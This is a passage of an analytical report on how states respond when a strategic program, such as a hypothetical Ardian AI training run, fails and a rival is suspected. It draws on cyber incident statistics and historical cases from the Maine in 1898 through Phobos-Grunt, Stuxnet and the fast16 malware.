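High stakes can also distort the investigation, so more effort improves attribution only if leaders are willing to accept that nobody attacked them. Axelrod gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964. Two days after North Vietnam attacked an American destroyer, the United States received ambiguous signs of a second attack. President Johnson used them to justify a resolution that opened the way to escalation in Vietnam, although the second attack probably never happened.

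Borghard and Lonergan see a further benefit in delay. While investigators work and officials decide how much secret evidence to share with allies, political pressure may ease and the two governments may talk. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham add that uncertainty about an intruder's purpose can help moderate leaders build a coalition for restraint. An Ardian minister who opposed a strike could point to the failing memory chips, and the hawks would have no proof to counter him.

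A government can also decide not to accuse anyone. In 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. Axelrod recounts that Syria did not even acknowledge the attack, because any effective response risked an escalation it could not accept. Syria kept silent more from weakness than from doubt, since there was little question that the attack was deliberate. But its silence shows that a government can let a serious attack on a strategic program pass. Secrecy can help both sides limit a conflict, and Lonergan argues in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that it gives calmer officials time to prevail.

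Embarrassment probably encourages silence too, although this is an inference from the incentives. To accuse Belmark in public, Ardia would have to admit that it had lost its model. Its citizens would conclude that either the engineers were incompetent or the security service had let a saboteur in. But an engineer who wants to avoid blame can still tell ministers in private that Belmark did it. Embarrassment therefore discourages public accusation more than it discourages secret retaliation.

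If Ardia does retaliate, it can still limit the damage from a mistake by doing less than it thinks Belmark did. Axelrod recommends this as a way to de-escalate, and compares it to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy in game theory. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so one misunderstanding can set off a long series of reprisals. The generous version is more robust when players may misread each other. Suppose Ardia and Belmark each respond with 80 per cent of the force they last suffered. After ten responses, the conflict would have shrunk to about 11 per cent of its original intensity (0.8<sup>10</sup>). This works only if both states judge intensity in roughly the same way, and Axelrod warns that adversaries may disagree about what counts as escalation in cyberspace.

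### What the record leaves out

The obvious objection to the statistics is that most of the recorded incidents were minor. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduces the 2022 edition of the dataset, which contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) count 429 in their journal article.) Espionage accounts for 61 per cent of incidents, and attempts to degrade or destroy a target's systems for about 11 per cent. On the researchers' severity scale, which runs from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death as a direct result), no incident scores above six. Governments that tolerated these incidents might not tolerate losing a program they thought essential to their survival.

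A defender of the tolerance view can reply that the low severity is evidence of restraint, since states with powerful cyber forces have mostly chosen espionage and disruption. This is a fair point about attackers, but it is weaker evidence of how a victim would respond to a severe attack, because the dataset contains so few.

The missing cases are a more serious problem for the question of unexplained failures. The dataset covers identified operations by states, so an episode will not appear if Ardia privately suspects Belmark but never says so. An accident that Ardia considers sabotage for a month before its engineers find the fault will not appear either. Valeriano and Jensen accept that there are surely countless operations nobody knows about. They also rely on public attribution, so if Ardia wrongly blamed Belmark for a guardian's act and everyone believed it, the dataset might record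 Belmark as the attacker.

A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF review roundtable (2016) raised a related objection, that a study of pairs of rival states will miss much of what non-state groups do, even though these groups are often important in cyber conflict. The 2022 edition notes when a third party initiated an incident, but still excludes criminal incidents and those involving non-state actors.

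Nobody knows which way the missing cases would change the result. Suppose that, besides the 272 recorded operations, there were another 272 failures for which a government privately suspected a rival. If none led to retaliation, the overall retaliation rate would fall from 33 to 16 per cent. If half led to secret retaliation, it would rise to 41 per cent. States should retaliate less often when they are unsure whom to blame, which is some reason to expect the lower figure. But a government that retaliates secretly has good reason to hide both the original failure and its response, so the higher figure is also possible.

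The gap in the record matters less for war than for covert retaliation, because a government can hide a small act of sabotage but can hardly hide an invasion or a bombing campaign. It might still hide its reason for going to war, so the missing cases could include suspicions that contributed to wars historians explain in other ways. The record is therefore stronger evidence that unexplained failures rarely start wars than that states usually tolerate them.

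### Whether restraint would survive higher stakes

Past restraint may also have depended on the circumstances. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis argue that cyber capabilities relieve pressure in periods of relative peace, because they give leaders a non-lethal option that frightens an opponent less than conventional weapons do. In an acute crisis, they argue, the same capabilities can be destabilising because they create more opportunities for provocation. An Atlantic Council analysis accepts that states have kept cyber operations below the level of war in day-to-day competition, but finds no empirical evidence that this would hold in a militarised crisis.

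Borghard and Lonergan concede much of this. They think the danger is greatest when the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate. A state in that position may have no suitable cyber operation ready and so turn to physical force. The weakness of cyber operations protects Belmark if Ardia wants only modest revenge, but could make a missile strike on a data centre more likely if Ardia wants to destroy Belmark's lead. In their book, Lonergan and Lonergan make another exception for cyber threats to nuclear command systems, where mistakes could be so grave that the usual reasons for restraint may fail. A government that believed AI would decide its survival might come to see threats to its training cluster in a similar way.

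Higher stakes do not necessarily lower the threshold for retaliation, because they make it more harmful to strike the wrong state as well as to ignore a saboteur. They also justify a longer investigation. And a training run can fail in peacetime, when leaders have time to wait. Under those conditions, the evidence gives Ardia's neighbours good reason to expect an inquiry, tighter security and perhaps a small covert reprisal.

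These replies all depend on the assumption that Ardia can safely wait, but its leaders may not believe that if they fear Belmark is about to gain a decisive lead. None of the recorded incidents or surveys tests what a government would do in that situation.

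## Failures that governments suspected foreign rivals of causing

Datasets of cyber incidents leave out most of the failures that a government merely suspected a rival of causing, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. In seven well-known cases between 1898 and 2019, something important broke down or blew up, and people suspected a foreign state. One was followed by a war and another by a trade embargo. There is no public record of retaliation in the other five.

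The most useful cases are an American radar failure in 1967 and the loss of a Russian space probe in 2011. In both, the suspicion that a foreign rival was responsible was wrong, and enough evidence survives to show how it arose and what ended it.

### Radars that seemed to be jammed

In 1967 the United States relied on three radar stations, in Alaska, Greenland and northern England, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. They would have given about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. On 23 May all three suffered heavy interference at once. It looked like jamming, which means deliberately drowning a radar in radio noise. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, reports that commanders of the time saw full-scale jamming of such radars as a potential act of war. The obvious fear was that the Soviet Union was jamming the radars to hide a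 missile attack. At the time, fighting was intensifying in Vietnam and the Middle East was two weeks from war.

The noise came from the Sun. A large group of sunspots had produced a series of flares and the strongest solar radio burst of the century at some frequencies. Nobody was measuring the Sun at 440 megahertz, the frequency the radars used, but an observatory in Massachusetts recorded an enormous burst at 606 megahertz. Knipp and colleagues think it virtually certain that the noise at 440 was also extreme. The Sun was low in the sky at all three stations, so some of the antennas were pointing almost straight at it.

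The US Air Force had been forecasting solar activity for only a few years, but its forecasters worked in the same Colorado mountain as NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Arnold Snyder, the forecaster on duty, had warned at that morning's briefing that a large sunspot group might disrupt communications. When the command post asked whether anything was happening on the Sun, he answered that half of it had "blown away". The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) explains that all three stations were in sunlight and that the interference faded as the solar noise faded. Both facts supported Snyder, since a Soviet jammer would have had no reason to match its interference to solar activity.

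Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted. Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, says commanders were confident of the solar explanation within an hour of losing the radars. Al Buckles, who was on duty that day at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters of the American nuclear bombers, remembered it taking about ten minutes. National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* says nobody called the president.

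### How close the bombers came to taking off

Knipp and colleagues claim that the bombers did not take off but "were nonetheless positioned to do so". This is a narrower claim than the one in headlines about the episode, which describe the United States as being on the brink of war. Neither of their two main pieces of evidence is a record from a bomber base.

One source is a 1995 presentation based on Air Force documents from the early 1980s. It calls the event a "near incident" in which agencies that did not know about the solar storm "made uninformed decisions", but gives no details of those decisions. The other is a set of online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who led the solar forecasters and died in late 2015. They credit Anderson and his staff with information that calmed people down and let the aircraft engines cool. Friends and colleagues wrote them to honour him almost fifty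 years after the event. Some contributors to the paper had close knowledge of what happened, but they too were mostly on the forecasting side.

Knipp told Pratt that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, but there are no detailed accounts of what each base did. She also thinks news of the storm may have reached President Johnson, because the 1995 presentation mentions decisions "at the highest levels of the US government". But that phrase refers to the decisions that depended on the radars, and does not show that anyone briefed the president that day.

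Strategic Air Command kept at least a third of its bombers on alert during the peak of the Cold War and regularly drilled their crews. In the mildest drill the crews ran to their aircraft, and in the next they started the engines. In a third, much rarer kind they taxied to the runway, and in the rarest they took off. Warm engines in May 1967 would show that officers were worried, but not that readiness was unusual, since crews also started their engines in drills.

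There is good evidence that American officers suspected jamming and took it seriously, and fairly good evidence that they readied some extra crews. There is only weak evidence that anyone came close to ordering the bombers into the air, and none that anyone considered ordering an attack. A launch would still have been dangerous. Knipp and colleagues point out that the storm was disrupting the radio links needed to recall the aircraft, and that crews had orders to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall.

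The forecasters may deserve less credit than they get in headlines. Acton observes that a false missile warning corrects itself when no missiles arrive, so this alarm would probably have passed within the hour anyway, provided no bombers had left by then. The forecasters did give officers an innocent explanation, and a way to check it, while the officers were still deciding. The Air Force expanded its solar forecasting afterwards. In July 2002 its forecasters issued a warning after a large flare, and a radar site confirmed that it had just detected several false incoming targets.

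### A Russian probe and the American radars

Phobos-Grunt was a $170 million Russian spacecraft meant to bring back soil from Phobos, a moon of Mars. It reached Earth orbit in November 2011, but the engines that should have sent it to Mars never fired. The failure happened out of range of Russian ground stations, so engineers had almost no data from that moment. The probe circled the Earth for two months and fell into the Pacific on 15 January 2012.

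The first prominent accusation came from Nikolai Rodionov, a retired general who had once commanded Russia's missile-warning system. Soon after President Medvedev threatened to prosecute whoever was responsible, Rodionov said that powerful American radars in Alaska might have affected the probe's controls. He probably meant HAARP, a station that studies the upper atmosphere with radio waves. In Scientific American's *Off the Beam*, the station's manager replied that the transmitter had been off since early September. By his figures, even if it had been on, sunlight would have struck the probe with about 130,000 times the power of the beam.

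Vladimir Popovkin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, told the newspaper Izvestia in January that Russian spacecraft kept failing on the far side of the globe, where Russia could not see them. He said he did not want to accuse anyone, but that powerful means of affecting spacecraft existed and he could not rule out their use. *Russia's space chief says failures may be sabotage* (Isachenkov, 2012) reports that no senior Russian official had previously claimed that foreigners had sabotaged one of the country's satellites.

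Popovkin had noticed a real pattern, but The Space Review's *The need for real “rocket science” to solve Russian spaceflight setbacks* gives an innocent explanation for it. Spacecraft often have to fire their engines about half an orbit away from the launch site, which for Russian launches means the far side of the world. They are also most likely to fail during these firings. The Soviet Union used to send ships to the South Atlantic to track them, but Russia later turned one ship into a museum and sold the others for scrap. The location of the firings therefore explained both where the failures happened and why Russia lacked data on them. Jervis warned about this mistake of overlooking that evidence for one theory can also fit another. Popovkin had spent most of his career in military space operations, so he may have thought of a hostile explanation first.

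By 17 January he and members of the inquiry were suggesting instead that an American radar on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, had hit the probe by accident while tracking an asteroid. NASA replied that it had never used Kwajalein for that purpose, and outsiders could check this. Reports of earlier asteroid observations named the radars involved, and Kwajalein was not among them. Two analysts also calculated that the asteroid was below Kwajalein's horizon both times the probe passed over, so a radar tracking it from there could not have hit the probe.

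On 19 January Popovkin conceded that the main causes were production and testing errors and engineering flaws. Satellite Today's *Popovkin admits engineering error main cause of Phobos-Grunt failure* (2012) reports that he still thought the radar might have contributed, and that Roscosmos planned tests to find out.

### What the inquiry settled

The probe's manufacturer tested the radar theory by exposing equipment like the probe's to a simulated beam. Zak's *Phobos-Grunt aftermath* reports that the computer withstood every simulation. Alexandrova's *Phobos-Grunt’s loss due to computer error, not external factors* cites a space industry source who told a Russian newspaper that identical electronics had survived the strongest radiation the radar could have delivered. The commission of inquiry rejected the theory at the end of January.

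The commission was less successful at explaining the failure. It found that two processors in the main computer had restarted at the same moment, which interrupted the flight program and left the probe waiting for commands. It said the most likely cause was heavy charged particles from space that had corrupted the memory chips. James Oberg, a former NASA engineer, asked Steven McClure, who led work on radiation damage at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, about this explanation. In Oberg's *Open issues with the official Phobos-Grunt accident report*, McClure calls two identical failures so soon after launch "pretty unlikely" and says that most of the failures he has helped to investigate turned out to be software problems, even when they looked like radiation damage.

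Other evidence pointed to faults at home. In leaked findings, the group that had studied the probe's control system blamed a design error and a lack of ground testing. According to Scientific American's *Controversy Surrounds Russia's Claim that Cosmic Rays Caused Mars Mission Failure*, even the official report stated that engineers had never screened most of the probe's 90,000 or more microchips for radiation. Friedman (2012), in *Phobos-Grunt Failure Report Released*, concluded that unsuitable parts and poor testing had doomed the mission before launch.

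The inquiry cleared the Americans without establishing what had happened. That is encouraging for cases such as Ardia's, because investigators may be able to clear a rival long before they find the fault. But the radar theory was unusually easy to test, because it concerned a particular device whose effects engineers could reproduce in a laboratory. A charge that Belmark's hackers had spoiled a training run and erased their traces would be much harder to test.

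The official explanation, charged particles, was also convenient because it meant no one was at fault. Zak notes that Russian officials had often blamed outside causes for the loss of spacecraft. A government that wants to avoid embarrassment can blame nature instead of a foreign rival, which is much safer.

Several other things made escalation unlikely. Phobos-Grunt was a scientific probe with no crew, so nobody died and Russia lost no military power. Popovkin only hinted at sabotage, which left him free to change his mind. The two countries also needed to work together in space. The United States had retired its space shuttle in 2011 and, as RFE/RL noted at the time, its crewed spaceflight relied heavily on Russia. Russia's response was mostly practical. It ran the tests, and Popovkin announced that it would launch three communications satellites to relay signals from spacecraft on the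 far side of the Earth, which would make another false accusation less likely.

Relations suffered a little. A deputy head of Roscosmos claimed that the United States had refused an official invitation to join the investigation. NASA checked with its staff who dealt with Russia and said it knew of no such request.

### The battleship *Maine*

In the case that ended in war, an expert inquiry increased the danger. The American battleship *Maine* was visiting Havana in February 1898, during a Cuban revolt against Spanish rule, when an explosion destroyed it and killed 266 of its crew. Some Americans blamed Spain at once, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine* records no immediate demand for war. Spanish officials in Havana had shown sympathy and concern, and most Americans accepted that the explosion might have been an accident. The navy's leading expert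 on explosives thought that a fire in a coal bunker had set off the ammunition stored next to it.

The U.S. Navy convened a court of inquiry, which seems to have tried to be impartial. In March the court concluded that a mine under the ship had caused the explosion, but that it had no evidence that anyone in particular was responsible. The public did not distinguish between what had caused the explosion and who was responsible for it. Once the court had found sabotage, demand for action became overwhelming, and the United States began to mobilise. It was at war with Spain by the end of April.

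Spain carried out its own investigation and concluded that the explosion had come from inside the ship. The finding had little influence in the United States. The Americans had refused to let the Spanish examine the wreck, which weakened the finding and limited Spain's ability to clear itself.

The cause is still uncertain. A second American board examined the wreck in 1911, after engineers had pumped out the water around it, and again blamed a mine. In the 1970s Admiral Hyman Rickover commissioned a study that found burning coal the most likely cause. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine* reports that some historians dispute this because they doubt the crew would have missed a fire in the bunker, but that evidence for a mine remains thin. The Americans acted on a false alarm if coal was to blame, or blamed the wrong party if somebody other than the Spanish government laid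 a mine. The case is the best example of a disputed explosion that helped to bring about a war.

The Naval History and Heritage Command judges that the loss of the *Maine* may not have caused the Spanish-American War but certainly contributed to it. The United States was already under pressure to intervene in Cuba, where the fighting had done great damage, and some State Department officials had favoured intervention a month before the explosion. The explosion seems to have mattered because it gave people who already wanted a war a reason that others would accept.

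### The engineers in Moscow

In March 1933 the Soviet secret police arrested six British engineers from the electrical company Metropolitan-Vickers and twenty-five Soviet citizens over damage to equipment at power stations and other sites. Prosecutors charged them with spying, bribery and "wrecking", the Soviet term for industrial sabotage. At their trial in April two of the engineers withdrew their earlier statements. Leslie Thornton said that he had signed his under pressure, and Allan Monkhouse shouted that the trial was a frame-up, according to the newspaper report *Moscow Trial*.

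The Soviet government probably did not believe its own charges. Vessey (2026), in *'Public Opinion in England Is Seriously Roused'*, places the case in a series of trials that relied on forced confessions and prepared the way for Stalin's purges. The timing was also suspicious, because Britain had announced that it would end its trade agreement with the Soviet Union in April 1933, and prisoners would be useful in negotiating a new one. An honest inquiry cannot restrain a government that has already decided on the verdict.

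The British response is more relevant to unexplained failures, because it shows how a state behaves when it believes that the charges against its people are false. A senior Foreign Office official wrote of a widespread feeling that the charges were "grotesque and hysterical". Parliament passed a law allowing an embargo, and the government imposed one when the court convicted Thornton and another engineer, William MacDonald. Britain had chosen a measure that would hurt the Soviet Union more than itself. According to the Evening Star's *Russian Aftermath* (1933), Britain had bought almost £20 million of Soviet goods the year before, more than 30 per cent of all Soviet exports, and had sold the Soviet Union about half as much. The main goods under the embargo had been worth about £10.7 million.

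The Soviet government answered with its own embargo, and the escalation stopped there. It released the prisoners in the summer, both sides lifted their embargoes, and they signed a new trade agreement in February 1934. The chairman of Metropolitan-Vickers even said he hoped for more Russian orders. It is unclear whether the British embargo won the engineers' freedom. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1933) predicted that if Moscow reduced the sentences, nobody would know whether it had done so because of the embargo or in spite of it. But trade gave both governments something to lose and, once the prisoners were free, an easy way to repair relations.

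### A submarine, a missile and a launch pad

In August 2000 the Russian nuclear submarine *Kursk* sank during an exercise in the Barents Sea, and all 118 men on board died. Senior Russian officers suggested that a NATO submarine had collided with it while watching the exercise. The United States and Britain denied this. Russia raised most of the wreck in 2001, and in 2002 its prosecutors concluded that a practice torpedo had leaked fuel and exploded. Russia did not retaliate, despite the deaths, the damage to national pride and a suspicion that lasted for almost two years. It probably helped that the officers had blamed NATO for a reckless accident rather than an attack.

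North Korea had better grounds for suspicion. Seven of the eight tests of its Musudan missile in 2016 failed. In October, a research institute run by North Korean defectors claimed that Kim Jong Un suspected American and South Korean spies and had ordered an investigation into imported computer chips, among other things. NK News' *Kim Jong Un to investigate espionage linked to failed missile launch* (2016) reports that the institute relied on one unnamed source. IBTimes UK's *North Korea's Kim Jong-un orders probe into two recent missile launch failures* adds the institute's claim that the minister of state security was leading a team of 60.

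The suspicion may have been correct. In March 2017 a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Irish Times as *America’s secret ‘cyberwar’ against North Korean missiles*, described a secret American effort to disrupt the missile program. The existence of that effort does not show that the United States caused any particular failure, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken* reports growing doubt about how well the effort was working. Kim's only reported response was to look for traitors at home, but a search like that can itself delay a program. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued that disrupting tests would be an effective way to stop the program, and other experts agreed that the best way to slow a program down is to make its owner hunt for the causes of failures. The search would waste the same time if the suspicion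 were false.

In August 2019 a rocket exploded on a launch pad in Iran. The next day President Donald Trump said on Twitter that the United States was not involved, and attached an unusually sharp photograph of the damage. A few days later an Iranian government spokesman blamed a technical fault. Iranian officials had some reason to suspect the United States, since press reports in February had described a secret American program to sabotage their rockets.

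Trump's denial is easy to overrate. Iran had not publicly accused the United States, and its government had its own reasons to call the explosion an accident, one being that it would not have to respond. The denial was also hard to verify, whereas anybody with the right software could check NASA's statement about Kwajalein.

### What separates the cases that escalated

These seven cases cannot show how often suspicion leads to action, because they are not a random sample. They are included because they became public and somebody wrote about them, and a case that ended in war is far more likely to be remembered than one that ended in a quiet repair. Only the radars, the *Kursk* and Phobos-Grunt are fairly clear examples of a failure that people wrongly blamed on a rival. None of the three led to retaliation, but three cases are too few to show that retaliation is rare. Even if one such failure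 in three led to retaliation, a random sample of three would contain no retaliation about 30 per cent of the time, since (2/3)<sup>3</sup> is about 0.30.

The cases are more useful for comparing conditions. Deaths do not explain why some cases escalated and others did not. The *Kursk* disaster killed 118 people and did not escalate, while deaths were not necessary for Britain and the Soviet Union to stop trading. Hostility does not explain it either, since the United States was on bad terms with the Soviet Union in 1967, with North Korea in 2016 and with Iran in 2019.

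Governments announced an official finding of sabotage in both of the cases that escalated and in none of the others. This suggests that expert inquiry restrains a government only under certain conditions. In 1967 the experts were already at work in the building, had their own data and gave an answer within the hour. The Phobos-Grunt commission took more than two months, but Russia was in no hurry. Both inquiries were able to clear the suspect, and leaders accepted the result. The court that investigated the *Maine* was honest, as far as anyone can tell, but its finding still helped to bring on a war. Ordering an inquiry gains time, but it is risky because a mistaken finding of sabotage will carry more authority than the rumours it replaces.

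However, nuclear weapons could explain the pattern just as well. Both cases that escalated came before these weapons existed, and each of the other five involved at least one state that had them. Fear of nuclear war may have done more than careful investigators to restrain states since 1945, but seven cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

| Case | Grounds for suspicion | Official finding | Known action against the suspect | Nuclear-armed state involved |
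|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maine*, 1898 | Explosion in a Spanish-held port during a revolt | Mine, culprit unknown | War | No |
| Metropolitan-Vickers, 1933 | Damaged power stations and forced confessions | Sabotage by the engineers | Arrests and a trial, then embargoes by both sides | No |
| US warning radars, 1967 | Three stations disrupted at once | Solar storm | None, though some bomber crews were probably readied | Yes |
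| *Kursk*, 2000 | NATO submarines nearby | Faulty torpedo | None | Yes |
| Phobos-Grunt, 2011–12 | Failure out of tracking range, American radars | Charged particles; radar ruled out | Public hints only | Yes |
| North Korean missiles, 2016–17 | Repeated failures, fear of spies | None published | None; reported inquiry at home | Yes |
| Iranian launch pad, 2019 | Reports of American sabotage | Technical fault | None | Yes |

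## Sabotage taken for accident, and attacks pinned on the wrong culprit

Governments also make the opposite mistake and take real sabotage for an ordinary breakdown. That keeps the peace at first, but the victim may learn the truth years later and respond then. A victim may also know it was attacked but suspect the wrong party. In either case, the correct explanation can guide a government's response only if it comes before the government acts. In the cases below, finding that explanation took between about a day and more than twenty years.

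### Centrifuges that broke too often

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Its standard centrifuge, the IR-1, came from an old European design that Iran never got to run reliably, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010).

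Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. It had 8,692 installed in November 2009, so at the highest normal failure rate, 10 per cent a year, it would have lost about 870 in a year, or 220 in three months. The inspectors' reports place the worst trouble between November and the end of January. If all the losses fell in that period, centrifuges were failing at more than four times that rate. The excess would be smaller if the losses were more spread out, and a chapter from the Project on Nuclear Issues describes unusual breakage throughout late 2009 and 2010.

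The IAEA had cameras outside the centrifuge halls. When its staff reviewed the footage, they found workers replacing machines at an "incredible rate", according to a Wired article excerpted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet*. The footage did not show why the machines were breaking.

The Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineering. This was a sensible first guess, and Albright and colleagues still took it seriously in December 2010, when the Stuxnet malware was already public. Most of the damage was in one section of the plant, which might have received a badly made batch of centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues thought it would be odd for Iran to have got worse at making the same machine, since an older section had run fairly well. They also noted that bad workmanship did not explain why the centrifuges had run for so long before failing.

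Stuxnet was a better explanation because its code contained the IR-1's operating speed. The malware returned its target to 1,064 cycles a second after an attack. In 2008, a government official who followed the Iranian program had given Albright's institute the same figure for the IR-1. But Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary because they could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet looked for. Three years later, Langner still warned that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Stuxnet was almost certainly built to damage these centrifuges, but the number it destroyed is an estimate.

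### Why the plant's engineers did not suspect an attack

The attackers behind Stuxnet tried to make the damage look like bad luck. An early version of the malware raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing the control room a recording of normal readings. Langner argues that it could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Instead, it strained the centrifuges so that they would wear out early and might break when no attack was under way. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) similarly concludes that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operator suspicious.

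The plant's tolerance of failure made the sabotage easier to mistake for accident. Iran had designed its control system to isolate a failing centrifuge and keep the others running. Each isolated machine appeared on the screens as a grey dot, and Langner points out that grey dots are visible in official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. Because the plant expected to lose up to 70 centrifuges a month, another ten failures would have looked like ordinary breakdowns.

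The Iranians had reasons to suspect foreigners. Albright and colleagues cite a January 2010 New York Times report that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged power units Iran bought in Turkey. Sabotage can also make a part faulty, so blaming the parts did not rule out an attack. Even so, the engineers seem to have looked first for faults of their own.

Iran did not find the cause of the failures at Natanz by investigating them. In 2007, somebody submitted an early version of the code to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until a later version spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. Langner thinks the early version might never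 have been discovered without this later, less careful one.

### What Iran did once it knew

Iran first played down the damage. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year before, but that vigilant staff had stopped it from doing harm. Six days later Ahmadinejad admitted that the virus had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The IAEA's figures implied much more serious damage. Iran may have understated it to avoid embarrassment or pressure to retaliate.

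Iran also paused enrichment at Natanz in mid-November without giving a reason. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) called the halt mysterious. Iran may have been repairing damage or trying to clear the malware from its systems. The program then continued. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the institute concluded Stuxnet had helped to slow Iran down but had not stopped it from stockpiling enriched uranium.

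The loss may still have hurt Iran more than these figures suggest. Iran Times quotes the institute's estimate that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. About 9,000 were in place, routine operation had broken another 1,000 or so, and Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed 1,000 more. Iran would then have had materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more.

Zero Day describes how learning about the sabotage also left Iranian engineers less confident in their computers and equipment. Langner's consultancy, the Langner Group, thought it made sense to see Stuxnet partly as psychological warfare. A state that has mistaken sabotage for an accident has good reason to look harder for sabotage the next time, and may then start to mistake real accidents for sabotage.

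Iran may also have retaliated with cyberattacks. In 2012 malware wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and denial-of-service attacks disrupted the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both. Many analysts think these attacks were partly a response to Stuxnet, but new sanctions on Iranian oil and banks gave Iran another motive, and nobody has shown which mattered more.

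Iran reacted faster when the sabotage was obvious. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes two later incidents at Natanz. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges. In April 2021 another explosion cut the site's power. Early reports said it had done no harm, but Iranian officials later acknowledged damage to centrifuges.

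After the 2021 explosion, Iran blamed Israel within about a day. Israel did not officially claim the operation, though it was widely believed to be responsible. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, up from its previous limit of 20 per cent, and it began to do so that week. Nuclear weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. President Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the sabotage. Iran was also negotiating over the 2015 nuclear agreement at the time, so the move gave it something to bargain with.

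This was escalation even though Iran attacked nobody. A state that believes a rival has sabotaged its program can respond by pushing the program further, which requires no access to the rival's networks and may be easier than a strike. The two episodes at Natanz also show that correct attribution does not always help keep the peace, since the Iranians were calmer while they were wrong about the cause.

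### Wrong results from working software

In April 2026 the American security firm SentinelOne published an analysis of fast16, malware that had stayed hidden for years. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates the malware's main components to 2005. Fast16 slightly changed the results of specialised engineering software, which appeared to work normally. It did not steal files or break machines.

An engineer who doubts a calculation will probably repeat it on another computer. The Fast16 malware spread through a facility's network so that the second computer would give the same wrong result, which would seem to confirm the first. A computer outside the infected network would have exposed the error, but the engineers would have needed a reason to use one.

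SentinelOne could not identify all the software that fast16 targeted. In May the security firm Symantec concluded that fast16 was meant to tamper with simulations of nuclear explosions. Zero Day, a publication by the journalist Kim Zetter, explains that the false results would have made a design look less successful than it was. The engineers might then have spent months trying to fix a problem that did not exist. David Albright, who founded the institute that studied Natanz, told Zero Day that he doubted the errors would ever have reached a real device. He expected them to waste time and lower morale.

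The victims were probably also less inclined to suspect their computers than they would be today. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that people still mostly trusted computers in 2005. Nobody had yet heard of Stuxnet, and a failed simulation has many ordinary explanations. If the target was Iran, the program's designers were already struggling with design problems and gaps in their scientific knowledge.

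However, fast16 may not have gone completely unnoticed. Symantec's *Fast16* says that the users' reaction "remains unclear" and that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies in the results. The malware contained separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have noticed something odd and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. The evidence is indirect, but if this is what happened, the engineers suspected the software without suspecting sabotage.

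### Who made fast16, and who was the victim

The best clue to who wrote fast16 comes from an unrelated leak in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One tool contained a list of software that American operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on how to respond. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelOne explains that the list helped operators avoid clashing with other states' operations and marked some software as friendly.

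The entry shows that somebody at the NSA knew about fast16 for years before the public did, but not that the NSA wrote it, since the list would look much the same if an ally had written it. Zero Day considers the United States, Israel or another ally the likely author, and that inference can be reasonable without confirmation from any government.

The victim's identity is also inferred. Albright points to Iran because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. He told Zero Day that he could not exclude other countries then working on nuclear weapons, such as North Korea or possibly Syria. It isn't clear when the attackers first used fast16, or whether any victim ever found it.

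Somebody uploaded a copy of the malware to VirusTotal in October 2017, according to Zero Day, and Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019. He and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk tried for years to work out what it did, and eventually used AI to help. AI may therefore shorten the time between obtaining evidence and understanding it, although it would not have helped anyone who had no reason to look at the file.

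### Antiy's reply

The Chinese security firm Antiy responded to SentinelOne within days. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* praises the technical work and accepts that fast16 is real, but criticises the reasons for publishing. SentinelOne's analysis appeared in April 2026, when negotiations between the United States and Iran were close to collapse and a renewed war seemed possible. Antiy argues that the disclosure told Iran and other adversaries that the United States had older and stealthier weapons than they knew, and was meant to weaken their confidence in their own defences.

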